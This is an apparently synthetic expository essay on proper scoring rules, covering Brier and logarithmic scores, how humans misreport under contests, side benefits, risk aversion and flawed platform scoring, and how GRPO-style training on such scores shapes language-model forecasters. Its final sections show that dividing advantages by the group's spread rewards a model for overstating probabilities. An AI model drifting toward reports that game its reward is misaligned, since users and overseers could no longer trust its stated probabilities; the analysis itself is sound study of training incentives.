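# Proper scoring rules as training incentives for AI forecasters

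## What is a proper scoring rule, and what does it reward?

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score, based on the stated probability and what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect to score better by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Meteorologists have graded forecasts this way since 1950, and economists and psychologists adopted the idea to get people to report probabilities honestly. AI developers now use the same formulas to train language models. The model forecasts an event, and once the outcome is known, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model.

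Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain tomorrow is 70% likely and must state a probability. The probability she actually assigns, 70%, is her credence, written q. The number she states is her report, written p. The two can differ. She might report 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to avoid blame either way, and whether that helps her depends on how she is graded. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how forecasters end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to work out the weather.

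### Two scores that work and two that don't

Brier's remedy now carries his name. Write y = 1 if it rains and y = 0 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, (p − y)². Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 is what a forecaster gets for being certain and wrong. A report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his published figures are twice as large as the ones here.)

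The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave rain a probability of p, the score is log p if it rains and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better. The maximum is 0 and there is no lower limit, so a forecaster who reports a 100% chance of rain scores minus infinity if it stays dry.

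Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. It treats scores as quantities to maximize, so the Brier score's sign has to be flipped. The expected score of a report p is calculated using the forecaster's own credence q. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

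It is easy to write a rule that fails this test. One such rule scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to what happened, so a report of 0.7 for rain earns 0.7 points if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is 0.7 and she reports p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so she does best in expectation by reporting that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery describe this "linear score" as intuitively appealing but improper.

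A rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and she earns one point whenever the outcome she called more likely happens. Reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all earn 0.7 points in expectation, so she expects the same score whether she reports honestly or exaggerates.

### Why honesty minimizes the Brier score

The proof takes two lines. A forecaster with credence q who reports p expects a Brier loss of

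q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²
= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) doesn't contain p, so the report can't touch it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. So p = q is the unique best report. For the forecaster who thinks rain 70% likely, the expected scores come out as follows (with natural logarithms):

| Report p | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
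|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The Brier column has its best value at 0.7, and so does the logarithmic column, while the linear column just rises.

If a forecaster believes the probability is 70% but reports 75%, her expected Brier loss rises by only 0.0025. Chance changes her score by far more than that on any single day, and it would take well over a thousand such forecasts before the added loss was two standard errors above zero. Strict properness determines which report has the best expected score, but not how much worse the score gets as she moves away from it.

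### The general form

The split into a part that the report can't touch and a part that vanishes under honesty is not peculiar to the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery prove, building on a result of McCarthy and Savage, that every proper scoring rule has it, apart from some rules with badly behaved infinities:

expected score = G(q) − (penalty for the gap between p and q),

where G is a convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. G(q) is the best expected score open to someone with credence q.

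A graph of the bowl G over the interval from 0 to 1 makes the theorem nearly obvious. When the forecaster reports p, she selects the line tangent to the bowl at p. The line's height at 1 is her score if it rains, and its height at 0 is her score if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is q, her expected score is therefore the line's height at q, which is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), where G′ is the slope of the bowl. The bowl never dips below a tangent line, so she can never expect more than G(q), and the vertical gap between the line and the bowl at q is her expected penalty for reporting p instead of q. If the bowl has no straight stretches, her expected score reaches G(q) only when she reports q.

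For the Brier score with its sign flipped, G(q) = −q(1 − q) and the penalty is (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If a forecaster's credence is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 incur the same Brier penalty, but the logarithmic penalty is nearly twice as large for the overconfident 0.9 as for the underconfident 0.5 (0.15 against 0.08).

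We can also interpret these shapes through the decisions people make with a forecast. Suppose a person loses c by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting soaked without one, so he carries it whenever the stated chance of rain, p, exceeds c. His regret is the loss he could have avoided by knowing the weather. On a wet day, everyone whose c is above p gets soaked and has a regret of 1 − c. On a dry day, everyone whose c is below p carries an umbrella unnecessarily and has a regret of c. If c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people, their total regret is exactly half the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery give a general version, which they credit to Schervish (1989): under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a sum of this kind, with some weighting of the thresholds c. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where the difference between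 a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk can change a person's decision.

The forecaster's report affects only the penalty for misreporting. The rest of her expected score is G at her credence, and because G is convex, it is highest at the extremes, where the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, about 0.05 at 0.95 and about 0.02 at 0.02. Someone who forecasts rain in a desert can score well without knowing any meteorology, so Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with "skill scores", which measure the improvement over a reference forecast such as the local historical average. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although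 for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to gather evidence as well as to report honestly what she learns. Suppose she can look at a radar image before she reports, and expects it to move her probability from 0.7 either up to 0.95 (with probability 2/3) or down to 0.2 (with probability 1/3). Looking at the image reduces her expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.085. Because G, the expected score of an honest report, is convex, evidence that she expects to be able to use never lowers her expected score.

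### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines it using rain forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run, it rains on about 70% of the days given a probability close to 70%, about 20% of the days given a probability close to 20%, and so on.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one day from another. Brier's paper has ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated and would average 0.21 on the single-event scale used here. The real forecasts averaged about 0.095, less than half as much, because they mostly gave high probabilities on days when it rained and low ones on days when it didn't. Brier pointed out that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies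 can't by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

If it rained on a fraction r of the days for which the forecaster reported p, her average Brier score over those days is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². This is the formula from the proof, with an observed frequency in place of a credence. If she is well calibrated, p is close to r and the second term is close to zero. The first term is small only if she has sorted the days into groups where it nearly always rains and groups where it hardly ever does. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and say the aim of forecasting is to be as sharp as calibration allows.

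An honest forecast can still be inaccurate, because properness concerns the forecaster's own credence, which can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster sincerely believes the chance of rain is 70% on days when it rains 40% of the time. Under a strictly proper rule, she expects to do best by reporting 0.7, but her penalty averages 0.33, while a report of 0.4 would have averaged 0.24.

### Where the rules came from

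Brier wrote for the U.S. Weather Bureau, where one forecasting section had tested his score for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy characterized all proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes, and in 1971 L. J. Savage used such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces later work up to Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, which also covers continuous quantities such as temperature. Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" in 1968.

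McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the buyer of the forecast could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Most later work leaves this assumption unstated. It is safe enough for a weather forecaster. Without it, a forecaster could also raise its expected score by making the outcome more certain, and the proof above would fail because q would change with p.

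### Three things called an incentive

People who write about scoring rules say that the rules "incentivize" honesty, and the word covers at least three different things.

The oldest use of a scoring rule is to set a payment. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled his paper as a problem about paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came, so that he would tell "his actual subjective probabilities". Boeken and his co-authors describe the same arrangement, in which the two parties agree beforehand on the rule that determines the payout. A payment works through something the weatherman already wants. If he cares more about his reputation for boldness than about the fee, we can't predict his report from the mathematics alone. McCarthy also allows in his letter that society may work better than the theory predicts, because people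 want to do what others expect of them, apart from any direct reward.

An incentive can also be a number used in training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compute −(p − y)² for a language model's forecast p of an event with known outcome y, and an algorithm then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The model isn't paid and hasn't agreed to any terms. Statisticians used scores in a similar way long before language models. Gneiting and Raftery describe fitting an ordinary statistical model by choosing the parameters with the highest average score on the data, which doesn't assume that the model wants a high score. Ordinary language-model training is another example. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the loss it minimizes when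 a model predicts text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

An incentive can also be a motive inside the forecaster, which picks its report because it expects that report to score well. Oesterheld and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that an expert, human or machine, reports whatever maximizes its expected score. In a footnote, they also assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI system. If both assumptions hold, the two-line proof applies to a machine as it does to a weatherman. But both are assumptions about the forecaster, and neither follows from the scoring formula.

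## When does a proper scoring rule make a forecaster honest?

The proof that honesty maximizes the expected score applies to a forecaster who meets four conditions:

- She chooses her report to maximize her expected score.
- An extra point is worth the same to her whether her score is already high or low.
- Nothing else she cares about depends on what she reports.
- Her reward depends on her own score, not on how it compares with other people's.

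(The proof also holds q fixed, which rules out forecasts that influence the event.) Real forecasters often fail at least one of the four conditions, and in many cases we can work out what they will report instead.

### A side benefit from a higher forecast

Suppose a company asks an employee how likely her project is to finish on time. The company pays her by the Brier score, but her manager likes good news, so she also gains from giving a high number. Let this side gain be b times p, measured in the same units as the score. Her expected total is

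−q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + bp.

The first term doesn't contain p. The slope of the rest is −2(p − q) + b, which is zero at

p = q + b/2.

If her credence is 0.7 and b is 0.2, she reports 0.8. If b is at least 2(1 − q), which is 0.6 here, she reports 1. If her manager prefers pessimism, b is negative and her report falls below her credence in the same way.

Even a tiny b gives the forecaster a reason to overstate her credence. If she overstates it by d, she loses d² in expected score but gains bd from her manager, so she comes out ahead whenever d is smaller than b.

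The company could reduce the distortion by multiplying the Brier payment by a. The employee's report then becomes q + b/(2a), so a larger a shrinks the distortion but never eliminates it, and the company has to know roughly how large b is to choose a. The company could also switch to the logarithmic score, which gives a report of p = q + bp(1 − p). If b is 0.2, an employee with a credence of 0.99 would report 1 under the Brier score and about 0.992 under the logarithmic score. With a credence of 0.7, she would still report about 0.74 under the logarithmic score.

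Someone who sees only the report can't tell how much of it reflects her credence and how much reflects her side gain. A report of 0.8 could come from a credence of 0.8 and no side gain, or from a credence of 0.7 and a b of 0.2. A long record might show that projects she rates at 80% finish on time only 70% of the time, but the record would look the same if she were sincerely too optimistic. The scoring rule adds an incentive that she weighs against her other preferences.

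### One prize for the best score

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that organizers rarely pay forecasters their proper scores outside experimental laboratories. Most run competitions and reward only the people at the top of the ranking. A forecaster in such a competition wants to beat the others, and she cares about her expected score only insofar as it helps her do that.

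Suppose Ann thinks an event is 80% likely, Bea thinks it is 90% likely, and whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, Ann wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event does happen, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier loss also rises by 0.0225, but that doesn't matter to her because the prize depends only on who scores better.

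Such a contest can also pick the wrong winner when everyone is honest. In an earlier paper with the same title, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) note that a perfect forecaster may have no chance of winning. For example, if three people forecast a fair coin toss and report 0.5, 0 and 1, one of the two extreme forecasters always gets a perfect score, so the one who reported the true probability always loses.

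People do exploit this. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict U.S. college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Witkowski and colleagues quote an interview in which he explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting. They put a forecaster who knew the true probabilities into a tournament of five questions with 30 other players. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. They picked the best distortion from many noisy simulations,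 so the true gains are probably a little smaller. The gain from distorting a single question mostly disappeared once the tournament had about ten questions, because luck matters less in a longer tournament.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning. Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. If R is a proper score that always lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, then each of the n forecasters wins with probability

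1/n + (1/n) × (her R − the average R of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. Ann's report affects only her own R, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score, which she does by reporting 0.8. She then expects to win against Bea 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% if she exaggerates to 0.95.

To keep forecasters honest, the organizers must accept a much less accurate choice of winner. In a field of n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many events, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version requires the events to be independent, and forecasters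 must also believe they are, so that news about one wouldn't change their view of another. Neither version works with the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit and so can't be turned into a probability of winning.

The lottery still gives Ann a reason to keep useful information to herself, because her chance of winning goes up when Bea's score goes down. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same incentive in tournaments that reward accuracy relative to other players. They quote a top-ten forecaster on the platform Metaculus who had started commenting less, especially when there was prize money, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share."

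### Platforms whose scores were improper

A platform can also make a proper score improper with an adjustment that looks harmless. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen showed that this had happened at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and at CSET-Foretell, a similar site on the same software. Both sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open, then multiplied the result by the share of those days she had a forecast in place. This made the score improper because a question closes early if the event happens, so the outcome determines how much the early forecasts count.

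In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after 52 weeks. The forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 from then on. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her whole score, and she loses (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. Her expected loss is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p ≈ 0.74. A forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%.

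The distortion can be worse than that. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They calculate a best report of 99.86%, but they put 1 into their formula where 0.01 belongs. The correct figure is about 88%, still far above 1%.

Sempere and Lawsen show one question where forecasters may have responded to this incentive. It asked whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, and the consensus started out much too high, roughly as the faulty score would encourage. One question is weak evidence, and they doubt that forecasters exaggerated deliberately. They suggest that users may treat their scores as feedback on how to forecast. If so, people could learn to exaggerate from an improper score without realizing that exaggeration improves their scores.

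Letting forecasters choose their questions creates a further problem, even with the ordinary Brier score. A forecaster who wants a low average, and whose average so far is 0.09, should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because an honest answer would raise her average in expectation.

Some forecasters value their points in ways that no scoring formula accounts for. A forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell commented under a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" could only come in about five years, when he probably wouldn't care about his score any more. This gave him a reason to forecast as though "yes" were the only possible outcome.

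### Risk aversion

Now take a forecaster with no side interests and no rivals, who receives 1 minus her Brier score in money. If she is risk-averse, an extra dollar means more to her when she has little than when she has a lot. Suppose she values money by its logarithm, a common way to model this, and her credence is 0.8. She maximizes

q ln(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p²).

The two payments factor into p(2 − p) and (1 − p)(1 + p). Setting the slope to zero and clearing the fractions gives

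q(1 − p)²(1 + p) = (1 − q)p²(2 − p),

and for q = 0.8 this becomes 5p³ − 6p² − 4p + 4 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.695.

By reporting honestly, she would receive 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. By reporting 0.695, she would receive about 0.91 or 0.52 instead. Misreporting lowers her average payment from 0.84 to 0.83, but it insures her against the lowest payment.

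Winkler and Murphy worked out this effect of risk aversion in 1970. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, extend it to all proper scores that pay the same for a report of 1/2 whatever happens. Under any such score, a risk-averse forecaster moves her report towards 1/2, and the more risk-averse she is, the further she moves it. They also show that small payments do not necessarily solve the problem, contrary to a common belief. With logarithmic preferences and no other wealth, multiplying or dividing every payment by ten leaves the report unchanged at 0.695.

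Armantier and Treich tested their theory on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants chose from a table of payments for 30 events, each a possible result of rolling two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew the true probabilities. With a maximum payment of about $9, people overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, switching near 1/2. The bias grew when the experimenters multiplied the payments by ten, which made the maximum slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A group that received a flat fee and only imagined the larger payments gave less biased but noisier answers. For the company with the optimistic employee, larger payments make her side gain matter less but may also make her report more cautiously.

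A stake in the event also changes what a risk-averse forecaster reports. Suppose a forecaster will receive a bonus if the event happens, whatever she reports. If she values money linearly, the bonus doesn't affect her report. If she is risk-averse, she lowers her report to earn more from the score if the event doesn't happen, since she will already be better off if it does. The Ouagadougou participants did report lower probabilities when they stood to receive such a bonus.

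A chance to bet on the event can make her report independent of her credence. Suppose each dollar she bets brings a profit of k dollars if the event happens and is lost otherwise. Let u₁ be the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and u₀ its value if it doesn't. If her credence is q, her best report p satisfies q(1 − p)u₁ = (1 − q)pu₀. At her best bet, provided she bets some of her money but not all of it, qku₁ = (1 − q)u₀. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels q and gives (1 − p)/k = p, so p = 1/(1 + k). Over a range of credences, she reports this same number, which depends only on the odds of the bet, and adjusts the size of her bet instead.

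### Correcting the reports, or paying in lottery tickets

One remedy is to measure the distortion and correct for it. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues observe how a person reports on events with known probabilities, then use that to correct her reports on other events, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (an example from their instructions). Their experiment showed that the correction is feasible, though it requires extra measurements.

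The other remedy, proposed by Hossain and Okui (2013) in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, is to offer a fixed prize and let the score set the chance of winning it. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, it doesn't matter how quickly the value of extra money declines for the forecaster. Anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should want the highest chance of getting it. The contest lottery uses the same principle, so it also works for risk-averse forecasters.

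The theory is sound, and experimental economists took up the method quickly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then checked whether it makes people honest. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a hidden urn was the red one rather than the blue one, and asked them to state that chance. Since the students had just been given the number, the experimenters knew what an honest answer was. The prize was $8, and the chances of winning it for a student told that red was 80% likely were as follows:

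| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the students heard that honest reporting gave them the best chance of the prize. One group also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of its reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see them. In a third group, which had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, 32.5% were false. A fourth group learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round, and its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

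When students who saw the winning chances misreported their beliefs, their reports leaned towards 50%, as risk aversion would predict under the ordinary Brier payment. But the lottery should have removed that motive, and students' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some students seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning whichever urn came up. One explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 in any case. A student who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point.

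Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task and asked people to choose directly among the pairs of winning chances. Most still didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance, so confusion about probability reports can't be the whole explanation. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa's *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre, but only by reanalysing the original data.

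Payments can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper payments produced better reports than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment. More recently, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods online with simply asking people. According to a summary of the study, the theoretical advantages didn't always lead to better data.

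The Pittsburgh students all faced the same scoring rule, and the most honest group was one that hadn't seen how it worked. Those students may have trusted the experimenters' advice, or just had no reason to report a different number from the one they'd been told. Either way, the honesty came from the students rather than the rule. Strict properness means that a forecaster who wants only the highest expected score will report what she believes. It doesn't establish that a person or a trained model wants only that.

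## How does a forecast's score change the model that made it?

The Pittsburgh students could study the scoring rule, misunderstand it or ignore it before they chose a number. But when developers train a language model on the same rule, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. After many adjustments, the model forecasts differently, even if its input never mentioned a score. Developers can make the adjustment in two ways, depending on whether the model calculates its probability directly or writes it out as text.

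### Following the slope of the score

Suppose a model turns a weather map into a single number z, and then turns z into a probability of rain with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The developers have a large collection of past days with known outcomes. For each day, the algorithm works out how much the score would change if z were slightly higher. Under the logarithmic score this slope is simply

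y − p.

If the model gave rain 0.6 and it rained, the slope is +0.4, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that z comes out higher on similar maps. If it stayed dry, the slope is −0.6 and the shift goes the other way. Now take all the days that look alike to the model, and suppose it rained on a share q of them. The average push on z is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p,

which is upward when p is too low, downward when p is too high, and zero at p = q.

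So training moves the model's report to q, as the two-line proof does for an honest forecaster. In the proof, q was the forecaster's credence, but for the rest of this section it is how often the event happens given the model's inputs. If it rains on 40% of days with the same inputs, training pushes a report of 70% down to 40%, and the calculation doesn't involve any credence.

Under the Brier score, the average push on z is 2p(1 − p)(q − p). It is zero when p = q, as with the logarithmic score, but it also shrinks toward zero as p nears 0 or 1. If the model gives an event a 1% probability and the event happens, the upward push on z is 0.99 under the logarithmic score and about 0.02 under the Brier score.

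Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, applies the logarithmic scoring rule to text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The token that did come next is the outcome. If writers follow a passage with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30% of the time, the training updates balance out when the model gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Developers were therefore training language models on a strictly proper score before they asked the models for forecasts. But the score applied to predictions of what people write, which can differ considerably from what happens.

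If a model outputs a probability directly, developers can also train it to make forecasts and other judgments by applying a proper score directly to known labels. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that sorts court documents for a public legal office and returns a probability for each possible answer without generating text. They note that this method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, without the noise from sampling answers.

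The method works only if every step from the parameters to p is a smooth calculation. A model that reasons for a page and then writes "0.7" doesn't meet this condition, because each word on the page is a random draw from the model's probabilities. No small change in a parameter turns a written 0.70 into a written 0.71, so the algorithm can't calculate how the score would change if the number were slightly higher, and can only make the whole answer more or less likely.

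### Scoring several answers to one question

Reinforcement learning does exactly that. Turtel and colleagues give their model a question together with news from before a cutoff date. One question, dated 3 December 2025, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model writes eight separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a final probability. The algorithm scores the eight probabilities against the recorded outcome and subtracts the group's average score from each one. The result is the answer's advantage, A. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters in the direction

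Σ Aᵢ × (slope of log π(answer i)),

where π(answer i) is the probability that the model writes that answer. Answers that scored above the group's average become more likely, and answers that scored below it become less likely.

Suppose there are just four answers, which end in 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The advantages are:

| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average if such events happen 70% of the time |
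|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

On any single question, the algorithm favours one of the extreme answers, 0.8 if the event happened and 0.5 if it didn't. The answer 0.7 scores best only on average, over many questions of the same kind. A proper scoring rule therefore needs a large and varied supply of questions to train a model to report accurate probabilities. A model trained repeatedly on one resolved question would do best by reporting 0 or 1, because that question has only one outcome.

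The advantage applies to everything the model wrote, including the reasoning. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches a dated news archive before it forecasts. Their algorithm also makes a search query more likely if the forecast that followed it scored well. They prove that the model's expected shortfall from a perfect forecaster is the sum of two gaps. The first is between what the whole archive supports and what the retrieved articles support, and the second is between what those articles support and what the model reports. A better average score shows that the sum has shrunk, but not whether the model searches better or reports better.

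The score itself never has to appear in the model's input. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the results of biological experiments with a prompt that asks for a probability from 1 to 99 and doesn't mention scoring. The instructions that Turtel and colleagues used ask for a "well-calibrated forecast" and leave out the scoring rule. Ye and colleagues do include the sentence "You are scored by a proper scoring rule" in their prompt, but they keep the outcome and all rewards out of the model's input while it is writing. In each case the algorithm uses the score afterwards, and the update would be the same if the model had no concept of a score. (Whether a model trained this way comes to pursue its score anyway is a separate matter.)

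### Comparing answers without creating a contest

Unlike the contest that gave Ann a reason to exaggerate, grading answers against their group creates no such incentive as long as the algorithm only subtracts the group's average score. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't make all of them more likely at once. If every answer had the same score, the updates would cancel out on average, so adding a constant to every score or subtracting one doesn't change the expected update. The group average isn't quite a constant, because it includes the answer's own score, but with G answers in the group, subtracting it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and doesn't change its direction. The honest lottery that Witkowski and colleagues proposed subtracts the others' average score in a similar way.

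The argument requires each answer's reward to depend on that answer alone. A score that compares one report with one outcome meets this requirement. Some developers add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, to keep a model's output varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group average then trains the model to produce answers that beat the others in the group, and that with two answers per question it cancels the bonus completely. A developer who added such a bonus when training a forecaster would lose the guarantee.

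### Dividing by the spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek developed for mathematics problems, is a widely used method of this type. In its standard form, it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This puts questions with large and small score differences on a common scale, but it also makes the score no longer proper.

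The damage from dividing by the spread of the scores is easiest to see with two answers per question. As Gao and colleagues point out, the better answer then gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores were, so only the ranking counts. Suppose the two answers are forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, and such events happen 70% of the time. The 0.8 forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so its advantage averages +0.4, while that of the accurate 0.7 forecast averages −0.4.

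Larger groups don't remove the problem. With the four answers in the table, the spread of scores is 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it doesn't. After the division, the averages for 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 become −0.64, −0.07, +0.29 and +0.42, so the algorithm now favours 0.8 most. High reports lose heavily when the event doesn't happen, which is the less common case, and those losses discourage exaggeration. Scores are also more spread out in that case, so the division shrinks the losses more than the gains.

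Ye and colleagues work out which report the divided scores favour instead. Let σ(k) be the spread of the scores that the model's various reports would get under outcome k. Dividing by this spread gives outcome k a weight of q(k)/σ(k) in the average update, where it should have a weight of q(k). Training therefore pushes the reports towards a shifted target,

q̃(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] ÷ [the sum of q(j)/σ(j) over all outcomes j],

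with the tiny constant added to each σ. The target equals q only if the spread is the same under every outcome.

Take the Brier score, with q = 0.7 and a model whose reports have already clustered around 0.7. Near p, moving the report by a small amount changes the score by 2(1 − p) times that amount if the event happens, and by 2p times that amount if it doesn't. The spreads are therefore in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. If the constant is negligible, the target is

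(0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.845.

The model was reporting the right probability, and training pushes it to report a higher one. Once the reports have moved to 0.845, the spreads are in the ratio 0.155 to 0.845 and the target has moved to about 0.927. The target then moves to 0.967, and then to 0.986.

### Why every smooth proper score ends up at certainty

Switching to another proper score doesn't help. Write S₁(p) for the score of a report p if the event happens and S₀(p) for its score if it doesn't. Properness means that the expected score qS₁(p) + (1 − q)S₀(p) is highest at p = q, so for a smooth rule its slope there is zero:

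qS₁′(q) + (1 − q)S₀′(q) = 0.

Under a proper scoring rule, if an event has probability q, reporting p = q gives the best expected score, and this holds for every q. At any report p, the upward slope of S₁, the score if the event happens, and the downward slope of S₀, the score if it doesn't, must therefore be in the ratio (1 − p) to p. For the Brier score the slopes are 2(1 − p) and −2p, and for the logarithmic score they are 1/p and −1/(1 − p). This ratio makes a rule proper because, when the event's probability is p, the expected gain from raising the report slightly equals the expected loss.

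Once the reports cluster around a value m, each score is close to a straight line over the narrow range they cover. An answer's advantage is then its distance from m multiplied by the slope, and the group's standard deviation is the spread of the reports, s, multiplied by the size of the same slope. Dividing one by the other cancels the slope. What remains is

(p − m)/s if the event happens, and −(p − m)/s if it doesn't.

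This is the improper linear score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The average advantage is (2q − 1)(p − m)/s, so if q is above 1/2, the highest reports in the group get the largest average advantage, wherever the group's reports lie.

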